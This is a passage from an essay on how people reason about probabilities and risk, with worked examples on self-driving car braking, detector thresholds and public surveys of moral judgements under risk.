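In 1978, Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it that gives a false positive 5% of the time. The question was how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. Eleven of the 60 gave the correct answer, about 2%, while 27 said 95%. Psychologists call the mistake *base-rate neglect* because it ignores the *base rate*, which here is one in 1,000.

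This mistake could make a car swerve when it should brake. In the earlier example of the person or the empty bag, braking was best if the chance of a person was between 1.25% and 40%, and swerving was best above that. If an alarm is right 9% of the time, the car should therefore brake, which results in 0.019 expected deaths. An engineer who thought the alarm was right 99% of the time would make the car swerve, which results in 0.05 expected deaths.

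The opposite mistake is to dismiss the alarm because nine in ten such alarms are false. A 9% chance of a person is ninety times the base rate and well above the level that justifies braking. The base rate also varies from place to place. If a person were present in one scene in 20, as might happen outside a school, the same alarm would be right 84% of the time.

A second look helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first look's errors. About 98 of the 99 people would set off a second alarm, but only about 10 of the 999 empty scenes would, so two alarms in a row would be right 91% of the time. However, a shadow that triggers a false alarm once will probably trigger another a tenth of a second later, so a different kind of sensor would usually be more useful than another picture from the same camera.

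### Presenting the same facts as counts

The detector problem is easier to solve with counts of scenes than with percentages. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, tested this with 60 students at the University of Salzburg. The students worked through 15 problems, including one about drunk drivers and car accidents. They saw each problem in two versions a week apart, one with probabilities and one with *natural frequencies*, which are counts of cases from a single group.

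Gigerenzer and Hoffrage counted a solution as Bayesian only if both the answer and the student's written working supported it. By this standard, 16% of solutions were Bayesian when the problem was stated in probabilities and 46% when it was stated in natural frequencies. In a shorter version that supplied some of the intermediate results, the figures were 28% and 50%.

The students' notes also showed their errors. In the standard version with probabilities, only 69 of the 433 answers were Bayesian, while 99 repeated the hit rate or adjusted it slightly. For the detector, that mistake would give about 99%. Other students multiplied the base rate by the hit rate and stopped there, which would give 0.1%.

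Counts make the calculation simpler because they already include the base rate. With 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, the reader only has to divide 99 by the total. Percentages of cases don't have this advantage. In a second experiment by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 15 students gave 60 Bayesian answers when the problems used percentages of cases and 66 when they used probabilities for a single case. A test report should therefore follow one set of 100,000 scenes through to the numbers of correct and false alarms, rather than state only that the detector raises an alarm in 1% of empty scenes.

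Later research confirmed the benefit but suggested that most people still get such problems wrong. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) is a meta-analysis that aimed to reconcile twenty years of studies. According to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018), the published analysis put the success rate at 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Weber and colleagues found that many people who received counts turned them back into probabilities and then became confused. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) replicated the benefit with 342 college students, but mainly among those who were good with numbers.

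Professional training does not remove the problem. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported that physicians reached the Bayesian answer only 46% of the time even when they received frequencies, the better format. A company should therefore have its engineers calculate how often an alarm is right, and use counts to help others check the result.

### How people weigh small probabilities

Someone who knows the correct probability may still give it too much or too little weight. *Prospect theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) proposes that people choose between gambles as if they had replaced each probability with a *decision weight*. The weight is generally lower than the probability, except when the probability is small.

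Tversky and Kahneman (1992) measured these weights with 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. Over three one-hour sessions, a computer showed each student gambles, such as a 25% chance of winning $150 and a 75% chance of winning $50. The student chose between each gamble and various sure amounts, which showed how much money the gamble was worth to them. Of the 25 students, 22 followed a fourfold pattern. They took risks when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, and avoided risks when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely.

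Tversky and Kahneman summarised the weights with this function:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Here p is the probability and g sets how strongly the weights depart from it. If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. The median estimate for losses was 0.69, which gives these weights:

| Probability of the loss | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
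| 90% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

The decision weights compress differences between small probabilities. A probability of 1% is five times 0.2%, but its weight is only about three times as large. This could reverse a decision about which path a car should take. Suppose one path carries a 1% chance of killing a cyclist and another a 0.2% chance of killing four people in a van. Expected deaths are 0.01 for the first path and 0.008 for the second, so the second is slightly better. Replacing the probabilities with decision weights changes the figures to about 0.040 and 0.054, which makes the first path look better.

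These weights come from gambles over money and may not apply unchanged to deaths. The function fits well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, so the figures for 1% and 0.2% are extrapolations. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. Their data at 1% were uneven. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equivalent to a sure loss of $3, or 1.5 times the expected loss, but a 1% chance of losing $400 as equivalent to a sure loss of $14, or 3.5 times the expected loss.

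The function is even less reliable for the risks of ordinary driving. It would give a one-in-ten-million chance about 150 times its proper weight, but the experiment included no probabilities anywhere near that small. Surveys in which people put a price on safety often show the opposite problem, with answers that hardly change when a tiny risk becomes several times larger.

How people learn about a risk also affects how much weight they give it. In experiments that Ralph Hertwig and colleagues published in 2004, people who read the probabilities tended to overweight rare events, whereas those who learned by sampling the outcomes tended to underweight them. Many of those who sampled never saw the rare event in their small samples. A safety driver who has covered the same route hundreds of times without incident may similarly come to treat a real danger as negligible.

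A good precaution is to write all the risks with the same denominator and multiply each by its severity before comparing them. The two paths above then have 10 and 8 expected deaths per 1,000 such encounters. Software does not distort probabilities in this way by itself, but an engineer may build the distortion into the car by adjusting a planner's weights until its choices feel right in a few sample scenes.

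### The pull of certainty

The French economist Maurice Allais described a related pattern in 1953. In a common version of his example, people first choose between these two options:

- \$1 million for certain
- a 10% chance of \$5 million, an 89% chance of \$1 million and a 1% chance of nothing

Many people prefer a certain \$1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of \$5 million, an 89% chance of \$1 million, and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. The second pair of options is the same as the first, except that an 89% chance of \$1 million has become an 89% chance of nothing in both options. According to the independence axiom, that shared change should not affect the choice.

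Professionals do this too. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers a version in which the prizes depended on how the Dow Jones share index moved the next day, and 53% made choices that violate independence. So did 46% of 98 Stanford students who bet on a football game, some of them for real money. In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the questions from the 1979 paper on prospect theory with 4,098 people in 19 countries. They replicated 94% of the results, although the effects were often weaker.

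A car company might overpay to eliminate a risk entirely. Suppose it can afford to fix only one of two equally common kinds of emergency. One fix would reduce the chance of a death from 1% to zero, and the other from 34% to 32%. The second fix would prevent twice as many deaths, but under Tversky and Kahneman's weights for losses, the first would seem about three times as valuable, because it removes 4 points of decision weight while the second removes 1.3.

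Certainty can have value of its own, since a person who knows they are safe can stop worrying and make plans. But this is a weak reason to choose the first fix, because a pedestrian would still face all the other dangers of the road. It helps to describe both fixes by the number of deaths each would prevent across the whole fleet, where neither would bring total deaths to zero.

### Unknown probabilities

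Daniel Ellsberg's best-known example, from 1961, is about ambiguity. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. But when yellow is added to both bets, most prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single estimate of the number of black balls can explain both choices, because the first suggests fewer than 30 and the second suggests more than 30. People seem to be choosing the bets whose probabilities they know.

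Ellsberg reported informal conversations, not a controlled experiment. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky ran one in 1995 and found that people's preference for known odds depended on comparing the two bets. They asked people how much they would pay for a bet that paid $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a chip drawn from a bag. People who considered two bags offered about $24 for a bet on the one with equal numbers of each colour and $15 for a bet on the one with an unknown mixture. People who considered only one of the bags offered about $18, whichever bag it was.

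A designer might have to choose between a familiar manoeuvre with a well-measured 1% chance of a fatal collision and a new one whose chance is estimated at between 0.2% and 1.4%. The familiar manoeuvre has the lower worst-case risk, so the precautionary rule that uses a range of probabilities would favour it. But if the middle of the range is the best estimate, that choice would lead to two more fatal collisions in every 1,000 uses. Someone who prefers the known risk should be willing to say that they accept those extra collisions. They should also ask whether further testing could narrow the range, because ambiguity about software is often temporary.

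### Mistakes and defensible values

Base-rate neglect is plainly an error. Anyone who accepts the detector's hit rate, its false alarm rate and the base rate must also accept the answer of 9%, whatever their moral views.

Ellsberg's and Allais's cases are harder to judge, because people may understand the probabilities and still care about something besides the expected result. A useful test is to show them the options in a different but equivalent form and explain the conflict. The statistician Leonard Savage, who defended the independence axiom, admitted that he had first chosen as Allais predicted, but he changed his mind after rewriting the options as a table of 100 lottery tickets. When Paul Slovic and Tversky gave students arguments for and against the axiom in 1974, however, most of those who had violated it did not change their minds.

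Some philosophers think such people can be rational. Lara Buchak argued in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a person may reasonably give extra weight to the worst outcomes of a gamble, even with accurate beliefs about how likely they are. This would justify some of the caution in Allais's choices, but not choosing differently just because the same option is described differently.

A designer's own caution also differs from that of the people at risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses respect for other people's preferences about risk and uncertainty. If cyclists still dislike ambiguous risks after they understand the figures, a manufacturer has some reason not to expose them to such risks. It should give less weight to a cyclist's mistaken belief that an alarm is 99% reliable, since the cyclist would presumably want the manufacturer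 to use the correct figure.

### Moral dilemmas with stated probabilities

Most of these experiments were about money or medical tests. Fewer studies tested whether people combine probabilities with numbers of lives when they make moral judgements. Shenhav and Greene (2010), in *Moral Judgments Recruit Domain-General Valuation Mechanisms to Integrate Representations of Probability*, scanned the brains of 34 volunteers as they chose between saving one life for certain and trying to save several others with no guarantee of success (Harvard Gazette, 2010). Shenhav and Greene found brain regions whose activity tracked the "expected moral value" of the options. Similar regions help people and animals weigh ordinary goods such as money and food.

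This suggests that the brain can combine the two quantities, though not necessarily accurately. The experiment also did not test how people respond to a chance of *killing* somebody, because the volunteers were choosing whom to rescue, and the uncertainty was about whether the larger group would survive without help.

In *Ethics Under Uncertainty*, Kortenkamp and Moore (2014) asked 140 college students whether it was appropriate, and whether it was moral, to kill one person to save many. Students gave lower ratings on both questions when the consequences were uncertain. In a follow-up experiment, neither the change in expected value nor a wish to avoid the worst case could fully explain the difference. The students also rated the killing as more appropriate than moral, so researchers can get different answers by changing one word.

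*Beyond killing one to save five* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that people combine probability with the number of lives at stake. In its main test of uncertain harm, a missile is heading for a house, and a man called Bob can destroy it with a rocket that may kill people in a field. Each of 616 participants read one version and rated from −5 to 5 how confident they were that Bob should fire. Approval rose with the ratio of expected lives saved to expected lives lost. At a given ratio, approval did not clearly differ between cases where Bob was certain to kill one person and cases where he had a 1% chance of killing 100.

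People were less approving when the *rescue* was uncertain. In another experiment with 603 participants, the deaths in the field were certain but the missile might miss the house. The ratio of expected lives saved to lives lost stayed the same, yet the average rating fell from 2.62 when the missile was certain to hit to −0.41 when it had a 1% chance of hitting. On the whole, people accepted killing four to save five for certain, but not killing four for a 1% chance of saving 500. Doubts about whether the rescue was needed may explain part of what Kortenkamp and Moore found.

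People also responded to ratios more than to totals. Ryazanov and colleagues found no clear difference in how people responded to killing one person to save two and killing 100 to save 200, although the second action saves 99 more lives on balance. Someone who wanted to minimise total deaths would feel far more strongly about the second case.

*Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier set of seven studies, described a plan that would save two people but raise the risk of death for a group of four bystanders by 25 percentage points. This always meant one more expected death among the bystanders, but the average rating was 1.55 when the risk rose from 0% to 25% and −0.55 when it rose from 75% to 100%.

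In a second experiment, the size of the increase had no clear effect, even among people who could remember both the starting and final risks. Raising the risk from 50% to 100% seemed to participants about as bad as raising it from 75% to 100%, although the first increase meant twice as many expected deaths. Ryazanov and colleagues found no such pattern in matching questions about investments, or when the plan reduced a group's risk instead of increasing it. This is another reason not to apply weights from money gambles directly to moral choices.

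Even when people saw two plans side by side, they still preferred raising one group's risk from 0% to 85% over raising another group's from 85% to 100%. With four people in each group, the first plan adds 3.4 expected deaths and the second adds 0.6. Their preference looks like a gross error, but it also fits the rule of minimizing the highest risk any individual faces. Under the first plan, everyone in both groups would face an 85% risk, while under the second, four people would be safe and four would certainly die. The experiment does not show whether participants were applying a principle of fairness or overlooking the starting risk.

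Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car designed to match public judgements would need to give more weight to a pedestrian's final risk than to the initial risk. I think designers should be wary of this. For example, a skidding lorry might already give a pedestrian a 60% risk of death. A self-driving car can swerve and increase that risk to 65%, or stay on course and expose an otherwise safe cyclist to a 50% risk. If the car compared only the final risk to the person whose risk it raises, it would stay on course, because 50% is less than 65%. Expected deaths would then be 1.10 instead of 0.65.

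The studies show that average judgements respond to both the probability of harm and the number of people at risk, but not always as expected harm requires. Most participants in the studies by Ryazanov and colleagues saw a single scenario, so a sensible average does not show that each person calculated expected harm. The probabilities were also at least 1%, which is far higher than the probabilities involved in ordinary driving. Participants may also not believe the probabilities they are given. Ryazanov and colleagues cite evidence that when a scenario says an outcome is certain, participants often substitute a lower probability, which also makes it unclear how to interpret answers to trolley cases.

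### When simple rules do better

Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that more calculation can be the wrong remedy for poor reasoning about probabilities when the probabilities themselves are poorly known. A complicated method has many quantities to estimate, and with little data it will partly fit chance patterns in the sample that will not recur. A simple rule leaves out some useful information but avoids fitting much of this noise.

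In 1999, Gigerenzer, Jean Czerlinski and Daniel Goldstein tested a rule called "take the best" on 20 real prediction problems, such as which of two schools had the higher dropout rate. A person using the rule checks the most reliable clue first and chooses on that clue alone if it distinguishes the options. If it doesn't, they move on to the next clue. Multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together, fitted the known cases slightly better (77% correct against 75%), but the simple rule was more accurate on new cases (71% against 68%).

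Another of Gigerenzer's favourite examples comes from investment. In 2009, Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared 14 ways of calculating an ideal portfolio with dividing the money equally, and found that none of the 14 was consistently better. They estimated that for 25 assets, the standard calculation would need about 3,000 months of data to beat the equal split.

The earlier case of the mattress flapping on a van's roof is similar. Multiplying a guessed probability by a guessed severity would give a precise number but add little knowledge. The rule "Keep well back from loose loads" requires neither guess, and an inspector can easily check that the car obeys it. Braking for any unidentified object in the lane is another good candidate for a rule, since it was the best choice over a wide range of probabilities in the bag example.

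That example also shows the limits of simple rules. We know that braking works over such a wide range only because we did the calculation. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking in Tempe was also a simple rule, and a bad one. A rule has to suit the conditions in which the car will use it, and designers can establish that only by testing the rule against alternatives.

The advantage of simple rules also shrinks as data accumulate. A manufacturer with millions of measurements of braking distances would be foolish to replace them with a rule of thumb. In 2018, Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed that simple rules can beat ordinary regression, but that methods in between did best, by reducing the influence of weak clues without discarding them. An investor with a poor rule can also recover from an average year, whereas a rule for cars that works well in almost every case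 may still lead to deaths in a rare one. Simple rules are therefore most attractive as cautious defaults for situations the software cannot assess, with calculation for those it can.

### Setting a threshold

Designers are subject to the same errors as everyone else. The professionals in these experiments were doctors and money managers, but nothing about engineering makes a person immune, and car engineers often make the same kinds of decisions. For instance, a designer who sets a detector's threshold chooses how much evidence the car needs before it raises an alarm.

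Suppose that a stricter threshold would cut the invented detector's false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, but also reduce its hit rate from 99% to 90%. In 100,000 scenes, it would lead to these results:

| Threshold | People detected | People missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| Stricter | 90 | 10 | 100 | 47% |

A designer would choose the stricter setting by looking only at the last column, but the original by looking only at the people missed. To compare the settings, we need to know how much harm each mistake does. In the bag example, a car that failed to brake for a person caused 0.79 more expected deaths than one that braked, so missing nine more people would cause about 7.1 deaths. Each false alarm gave the following motorist a 1% chance of dying, so avoiding 899 of them would prevent about 9.0 deaths, and the stricter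 setting would save about two lives overall.

But if the motorist's risk were 0.7% instead of 1%, the stricter threshold would save only 6.3 lives by avoiding false alarms and lose 7.1 by failing to detect people, so the original threshold would be better. The right setting depends on a difference of 0.3 percentage points, and the evidence on decision weights gives no reason to trust anyone's intuition about a difference that small. The designer needs to measure the risk to following motorists, or at least report the range of values for which the chosen threshold remains better.

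## Asking the public about risk

Engineers can measure how often hard braking kills a following motorist, but they cannot measure how much risk that motorist should bear to protect someone who may be lying in the road. One approach is to ask road users. Their answers are *stated preferences*, meaning what people say in a survey they would choose or approve of, rather than what they do.

Researchers must make several choices before asking the public about risk. They can leave the probabilities unknown or state them, using numbers or pictures. They can offer two options or a sliding scale, make the participant an observer or a passenger, and describe near-certain crashes or tiny risks. They must also decide what to do about people who misunderstand the task.

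The main surveys on self-driving cars differ in these choices. Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, asked whether a car should brake in its lane or swerve. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, added probabilities to the trolley problem. In 2024 they surveyed Germans, who positioned a car between two others, and in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (2025) they put the question to people in eight countries.

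| Survey | Participants | Risks | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meder and colleagues, first experiment | 872 people online | 20% to 80%, or unknown | Stay in lane or swerve |
| Krügel and Uhl, 2022 | 1,011 people in the US | From 100% down to 0.2% | Endanger five people or one |
| Krügel and Uhl, 2024 | 1,807 people in Germany | "Very small", drawn as bars | Position on a 99-step scale |
| Krügel and Uhl, 2025 | Almost 11,000 people in eight countries | Everyday traffic risks | Position in the lane |

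### Known and unknown probabilities

In Meder and colleagues' first experiment, a pedestrian suddenly appears in front of a car. The car can brake hard in its lane and perhaps hit the pedestrian, or brake while swerving and perhaps hit a bystander on the pavement. According to a Society for Risk Analysis press release, *To crash or swerve?* (2018), participants read that the chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%. Some read that the chance of hitting the bystander was 50%, while others read that the car's systems could not estimate it, a case of ambiguity.

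Nobody wanted the car to swerve when the pedestrian's risk was 20% and the bystander's was 50%. When both risks were 50%, more than 85% of respondents wanted the car to stay in its lane, according to the television station CW Omaha. That share fell to about 70% when the bystander's risk was unknown.

People who cared only about expected harm would be indifferent between two equal risks, and if they picked at random, about half would choose each manoeuvre. Far more than half chose to stay, so something besides expected harm must have favoured staying. Meder and colleagues explain this preference by saying that braking in lane follows the ordinary rules of driving and keeps the car easier to control. Careless answering is an unlikely explanation, because some careless participants would also have chosen to swerve when the risks were 20% and 50%.

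Meder and colleagues conclude that people see braking in lane as a reasonable default even when it does not minimise expected loss. The last part of that claim rests on the case where the pedestrian's risk is 80% and the bystander's is 50%, so that staying in lane leads to 30 more collisions in every 100 such emergencies. Equal risks cannot establish it, because neither manoeuvre then has the lower expected loss. Answers varied considerably with the stated probabilities, so the default evidently has less support when staying in lane is riskier than swerving. But three levels of risk are too few to locate the point at which most people would abandon the default. A survey could find that point by raising the pedestrian's risk from 50% in steps of five percentage points.

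When the bystander's risk became unknown, the share of participants who wanted the car to swerve rose from under 15% to about 30%. This is surprising, because people who dislike unknown odds, as in Ellsberg's urn, should have become less willing to swerve. Perhaps participants guessed the risk themselves, for instance by assuming that someone on the pavement would probably get out of the way. The researchers could have tested this by asking participants to estimate the risk. Without those estimates, we cannot tell whether people were responding to ambiguity itself or to a probability they had made up.

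The choice of answers offered also matters. Mobility Lab reports that when the bystander's risk was unknown, 70% favoured staying in lane for both human drivers and self-driving cars. But when another question included the answer "never swerve", *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) reports that a consistently larger share chose it for self-driving cars. Two people who both choose "stay" in one scenario may therefore want different policies. One might want the car to swerve if the pedestrian's risk rose to 95%, while the other would want it to stay in lane at any probability. A designer needs to know how many people hold each view.

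### Giving the five a chance of escape

Krügel and Uhl's 2022 paper contains three studies, and each participant judged only one dilemma. The first study compared the standard trolley problem with a version in which the five people on the track had a 1% chance of getting away in time. In the standard version, 92% of participants would sacrifice the one person to save the five, compared with 91% in the version with a chance of escape.

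This result counts against the rule of least collision probability, which says the trolley should continue towards the five because the chance that anyone dies is then 99% instead of 100%. Only 9% of participants gave that answer. The result also fits poorly with the idea that people judge differently as soon as a case involves a probability, which Nyholm and Smids's phrase "categorically different" might suggest.

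It is only weak evidence against that idea, though. The three studies had ten conditions in total, so each condition had about 100 participants if the groups were of similar size. With groups that small, a real difference of seven percentage points could easily go undetected by chance. And if participants had already discounted the stated certainty of the five deaths, an explicit 1% would have added little new information.

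The second study increased the five people's chance of escape to 20%, 50% and 80%. Support for sacrificing the one person fell gradually, reaching 49% when the chance of escape was 80%.

The third study replaced the trolley with an empty self-driving car approaching a narrow stretch of road. The car could endanger five road workers on one side or a single worker on the other. The chance of an accident was always 1% on the single worker's side, and 1%, 0.8%, 0.5% or 0.2% on the group's side. When the two chances were equal, 90% of respondents would endanger the single worker, and support for this choice again fell gradually as the group's risk fell. Krügel describes the answers as virtually identical to those in the second study.

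The two studies used the same ratios of expected deaths, assuming that an accident kills everyone on that side:

| Group's risk as a share of the single person's | Expected deaths with the trolley: five or one | Expected deaths with the car: five or one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 or 1 | 0.05 or 0.01 |
| 80% | 4 or 1 | 0.04 or 0.01 |
| 50% | 2.5 or 1 | 0.025 or 0.01 |
| 20% | 1 or 1 | 0.01 or 0.01 |

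If everyone had minimised expected deaths, support for sacrificing the one person would have stayed close to its starting level in the first three rows. It fell sooner, so some people must have used another standard or misjudged the comparison. They might, for example, have thought it unfair to sentence one person to certain death when five others would each face a 50% risk.

The gradual fall describes the group, not necessarily each person in it. Each participant gave only one answer, so the same curve could come from people who have sharp cut-offs at different levels of risk, or from people who gradually become less sure as the two options get closer. Krügel reports that the influence of risk was "steady and gradual", which is true of the percentages. Researchers would have to ask the same person about several levels of risk to find out whether it is also true of individuals.

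### Why an even split is hard to interpret

At a 20% risk for the group, the expected number of deaths is 5 × 0.2 = 1, the same as for the single person. People who minimise expected deaths have no reason to prefer either option, so they might well split evenly. People who found the comparison too hard and guessed would also split evenly, so the 49% fits both explanations.

It also fits a third account, in which people follow one of two opposing rules. Some want to avoid the worst possible outcome, so they would sacrifice the one because the other option might kill five. Others want to minimise the chance that anybody dies, so they would endanger the five because a 20% chance of a fatal accident is better than a certain death. If the sample contained equal numbers of each group, the result would again be close to 50%.

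A further condition, with a group risk of 10%, would separate careful weighing from guessing. The expected deaths would then be 0.5 for the group and 1 for the single person. The table shows the share who would sacrifice the single person if everyone followed the same approach:

| Approach | Group's risk is 20% | Group's risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected deaths | About 50% | 0% |
| Guess | About 50% | About 50% |
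| Avoid the worst possible outcome | 100% | 100% |
| Minimise the chance of any death | 0% | 0% |

If support stayed near 50% at the lower risk, careful weighing could not explain it, but guessing or an even mixture of the last two approaches could. Asking the same people again a week later would help to tell these apart, because someone with a rule should give the same answer twice, while someone who guesses will change theirs about half the time. Adding a third option, "both are equally acceptable", would also help, because people who weigh carefully could choose it at 20% but would have no reason to at 10%.

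Inattention alone cannot explain the even split. In the standard trolley problem, 8% of participants let the five die. Even if all of them had answered at random, and as many random answers had gone the other way, only 16% of the sample would have been guessing. But people who answer an easy question confidently may still guess when comparing a 20% risk to five people with one certain death.

Meder and colleagues also tested a case with equal expected harm, but more than 85% of their participants chose the same manoeuvre. A lopsided result in such a case shows that people care about something other than expected harm, in that instance staying in lane, while an even split shows much less about what they care about.

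### From one in a hundred to one in ten million

People gave similar answers about the trolley and the self-driving car, although the car's risks were 100 times smaller. Krügel and Uhl take this as a sign that trolley problems can shed light on more realistic traffic. The similarity does suggest that the trolley's dramatic setting makes little difference to how people compare one group with another.

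These studies provide weaker evidence about whether people understand how small the risks are. *Scope sensitivity* is how much answers change when the probability or the number of people at stake changes. In these studies, a person who compares expected deaths should give the same answer after both risks shrink by a factor of 100, because the ratio between them stays the same. A person who looks only at the digits in "1.0%" and "0.2%" will also give the same answer. The studies therefore show sensitivity to *relative* risk but cannot test sensitivity to absolute risk.

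To test that, a survey has to weigh the risks against something that does not shrink with them, such as a delay. Participants could say how many minutes they would add to a journey to remove a risk to a road worker. Some would consider a 1% risk and others a 0.01% risk. The first risk is 100 times as large, so the two groups should accept very different delays. If both groups said about two minutes, their answers would be a poor guide to how fast a car should drive.

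The smallest accident risk in these studies, 0.2%, is still high by the standards of ordinary driving. It is 20,000 times the one-in-ten-million chance in Krügel's example of a car passing a cyclist. A car with a 0.2% risk of hitting workers at every set of roadworks would hit them about once in 500 visits, and nobody would allow it on the road.

The 2024 survey avoided the problem by giving no number. Participants read that the probability of a collision was very small but not zero. This description is true of real traffic and doesn't require people to imagine one in ten million, which is hard to do. But one participant may have imagined one in 1,000 while another imagined one in a billion.

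### Positioning a car with a slider

Krügel and Uhl showed each participant in the 2024 survey a picture of a yellow self-driving car between two other road users. Participants could move the yellow car sideways in 99 steps. Moving it closer to one neighbour made a collision with that neighbour more likely and with the other less likely. Red bars under the neighbours showed these probabilities. The total probability of a collision was lowest in the middle and rose more and more steeply towards either side. The yellow car could hit only one neighbour, and any collision would kill everybody in the vehicles involved.

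Each participant saw one of 29 versions of the scene. The neighbours could be two cars with different numbers of passengers, or a car and a cyclist. In some versions the yellow car was empty, and in others participants imagined themselves inside it. The starting position was random, so that it could not pull everyone's answers in the same direction.

When each neighbouring car had one passenger, participants left the empty yellow car almost exactly in the middle. As the number of passengers in one neighbour increased, they moved the yellow car away from it by about 2.2 steps per additional passenger. This trend amounts to about nine steps when one car carries five passengers and the other carries one. The middle position minimises the total chance of a collision, so participants who moved the car off centre accepted a higher total chance in return for a lower chance of the worst collision.

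The regression results imply that individual answers varied around the trend with a standard deviation of about 19 steps, twice the size of the nine-step shift. Some of that variation must be imprecision. In a follow-up, Krügel and Uhl asked 51 people to put the car where their own chance of a collision was lowest. The average position was 49.5, almost exactly central, but the standard error implies a standard deviation of more than 12 steps between individual answers. One person's position on the scale is therefore a poor measure of what that person values, although the average of several hundred people's positions can be a good measure of what they value as a group.

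Pictures can also bring in habits that the researchers did not ask about. Participants moved the car almost four steps less when the fuller car was on the right than when it was on the left. Krügel and Uhl suggest that this reflects a German traffic rule, under which drivers in a jam must leave a corridor for emergency vehicles between the far left lane and the others. That seems plausible, and the effect is nearly as large as that of two additional passengers. They could detect it because they showed each scene with a pair of cars in mirror image too. The review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* argues that virtual reality can make such studies more relevant to engineers by bringing them closer to real situations, but it might also strengthen habits, since participants who feel as if they are driving may steer as they usually do.

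Between a cyclist and a car with one passenger, participants placed the yellow car slightly further from the cyclist, though the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.088). Cyclists' greater vulnerability cannot explain the difference, because every collision in the survey was fatal to everyone involved. Krügel and Uhl suggest that cyclists might deserve the extra room because they impose less risk on others. The evidence is too weak to support firm conclusions, and the 2025 survey found no allowance for cyclists in any country beyond what their vulnerability would justify.

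### A direction but not an exchange rate

A designer would like to know how much extra collision probability people will accept to protect a car with five passengers instead of one. The nine-step shift doesn't give this *exchange rate* between probability and deaths unless we also know how fast the probabilities change.

Suppose each step towards a neighbour multiplies the chance of hitting it by g, and each step away divides the chance by g. The two chances are equal in the middle. After x steps from the middle away from the fuller car, the chance of hitting the emptier car is g²ˣ times the chance of hitting the fuller one.

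A participant who thinks this is the best position must believe that a tiny further move would do as much harm as good. The move raises one chance and lowers the other, each in proportion to its current size. The two effects balance only if a collision with the fuller car is g²ˣ times as bad as a collision with the emptier one. For a shift of nine steps, this gives:

| Change in probability per step | How bad the collision with five passengers is, compared with one |
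|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 5.6 times |
| 20% | 27 times |

The same position of the car could therefore mean that people barely care about the four additional deaths, that they count each death about equally, or that they are extremely averse to large accidents. Krügel and Uhl could calculate a figure from the formula behind their red bars, but participants saw only the bars, so the figure would depend on how accurately participants read them. The survey does show that people want the car to give more room to the neighbour with more passengers.

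Economists usually estimate exchange rates with a *stated choice* experiment. Participants choose between options that differ in several features, and researchers use a statistical model to infer how much weight participants gave each feature. Huang (2020) describes a 2017 experiment on deaths caused by self-driving and conventional cars. Participants gave a death caused by a software bug about four times the weight of a death caused by a conventional car, and a death caused by hacking 5.5 times the weight. Designers could put these rates into a formula, whether or not they should.

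A similar experiment could vary probability and the number of deaths separately. For example, participants might choose between a one-in-1,000 chance of killing five people and a three-in-1,000 chance of killing one. If they were evenly divided, and further questions ruled out guessing, the typical participant would be treating five deaths as three times as bad as one. The 2022 studies by Krügel and Uhl came close to this design by varying the group's risk in known amounts. But they always compared five people with one, so they cannot show whether people would treat ten deaths as twice as bad as five.

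### Observers and passengers

Bonnefon and colleagues found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers but did not want to buy one. The results of the 2024 survey seem more encouraging. When participants imagined themselves in the yellow car, any move away from the middle increased their own risk of dying. They still moved it away from the neighbouring car with more passengers, by about 1.6 steps per additional passenger, compared with 2.2 steps when the yellow car was empty. The difference is not statistically significant.

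Krügel and Uhl made a second comparison because a crash also kills the person in the yellow car. If that car has one occupant and the neighbouring cars have two and one, the possible death tolls are three and two. They therefore compared this case with one in which the yellow car is empty and the neighbouring cars have three and two occupants. They found no significant difference in any of these matched pairs.

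The estimated difference of 0.55 steps per passenger has a standard error of 0.81, so the data are compatible both with no effect and with one that halves the shift. The only reasonably clear finding is that people did not become wholly selfish. In five of the eight versions with participants on board and unequal neighbours, the average position was significantly away from the middle, the safest place for them.

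Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more altruistic about risks than about certain deaths, just as someone is readier to enter a burning building if they might survive. That is believable, but a smaller sacrifice is also easier to make. These participants were asked to give up a small part of their safety, whereas those in the trolley-style surveys were asked to give up their lives.

A more serious problem with comparing the two surveys is that the conflict in the earlier one appeared when the researchers asked what people would buy, whereas Krügel and Uhl asked only where the car should drive. Their result matches the first half of the earlier finding but does not test the second half. A better test would describe one car that always keeps to the middle and another that moves a little towards the side with fewer people, and ask participants which they would buy. Krügel and Uhl propose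 a version in which participants lose real money whenever "their" car crashes.

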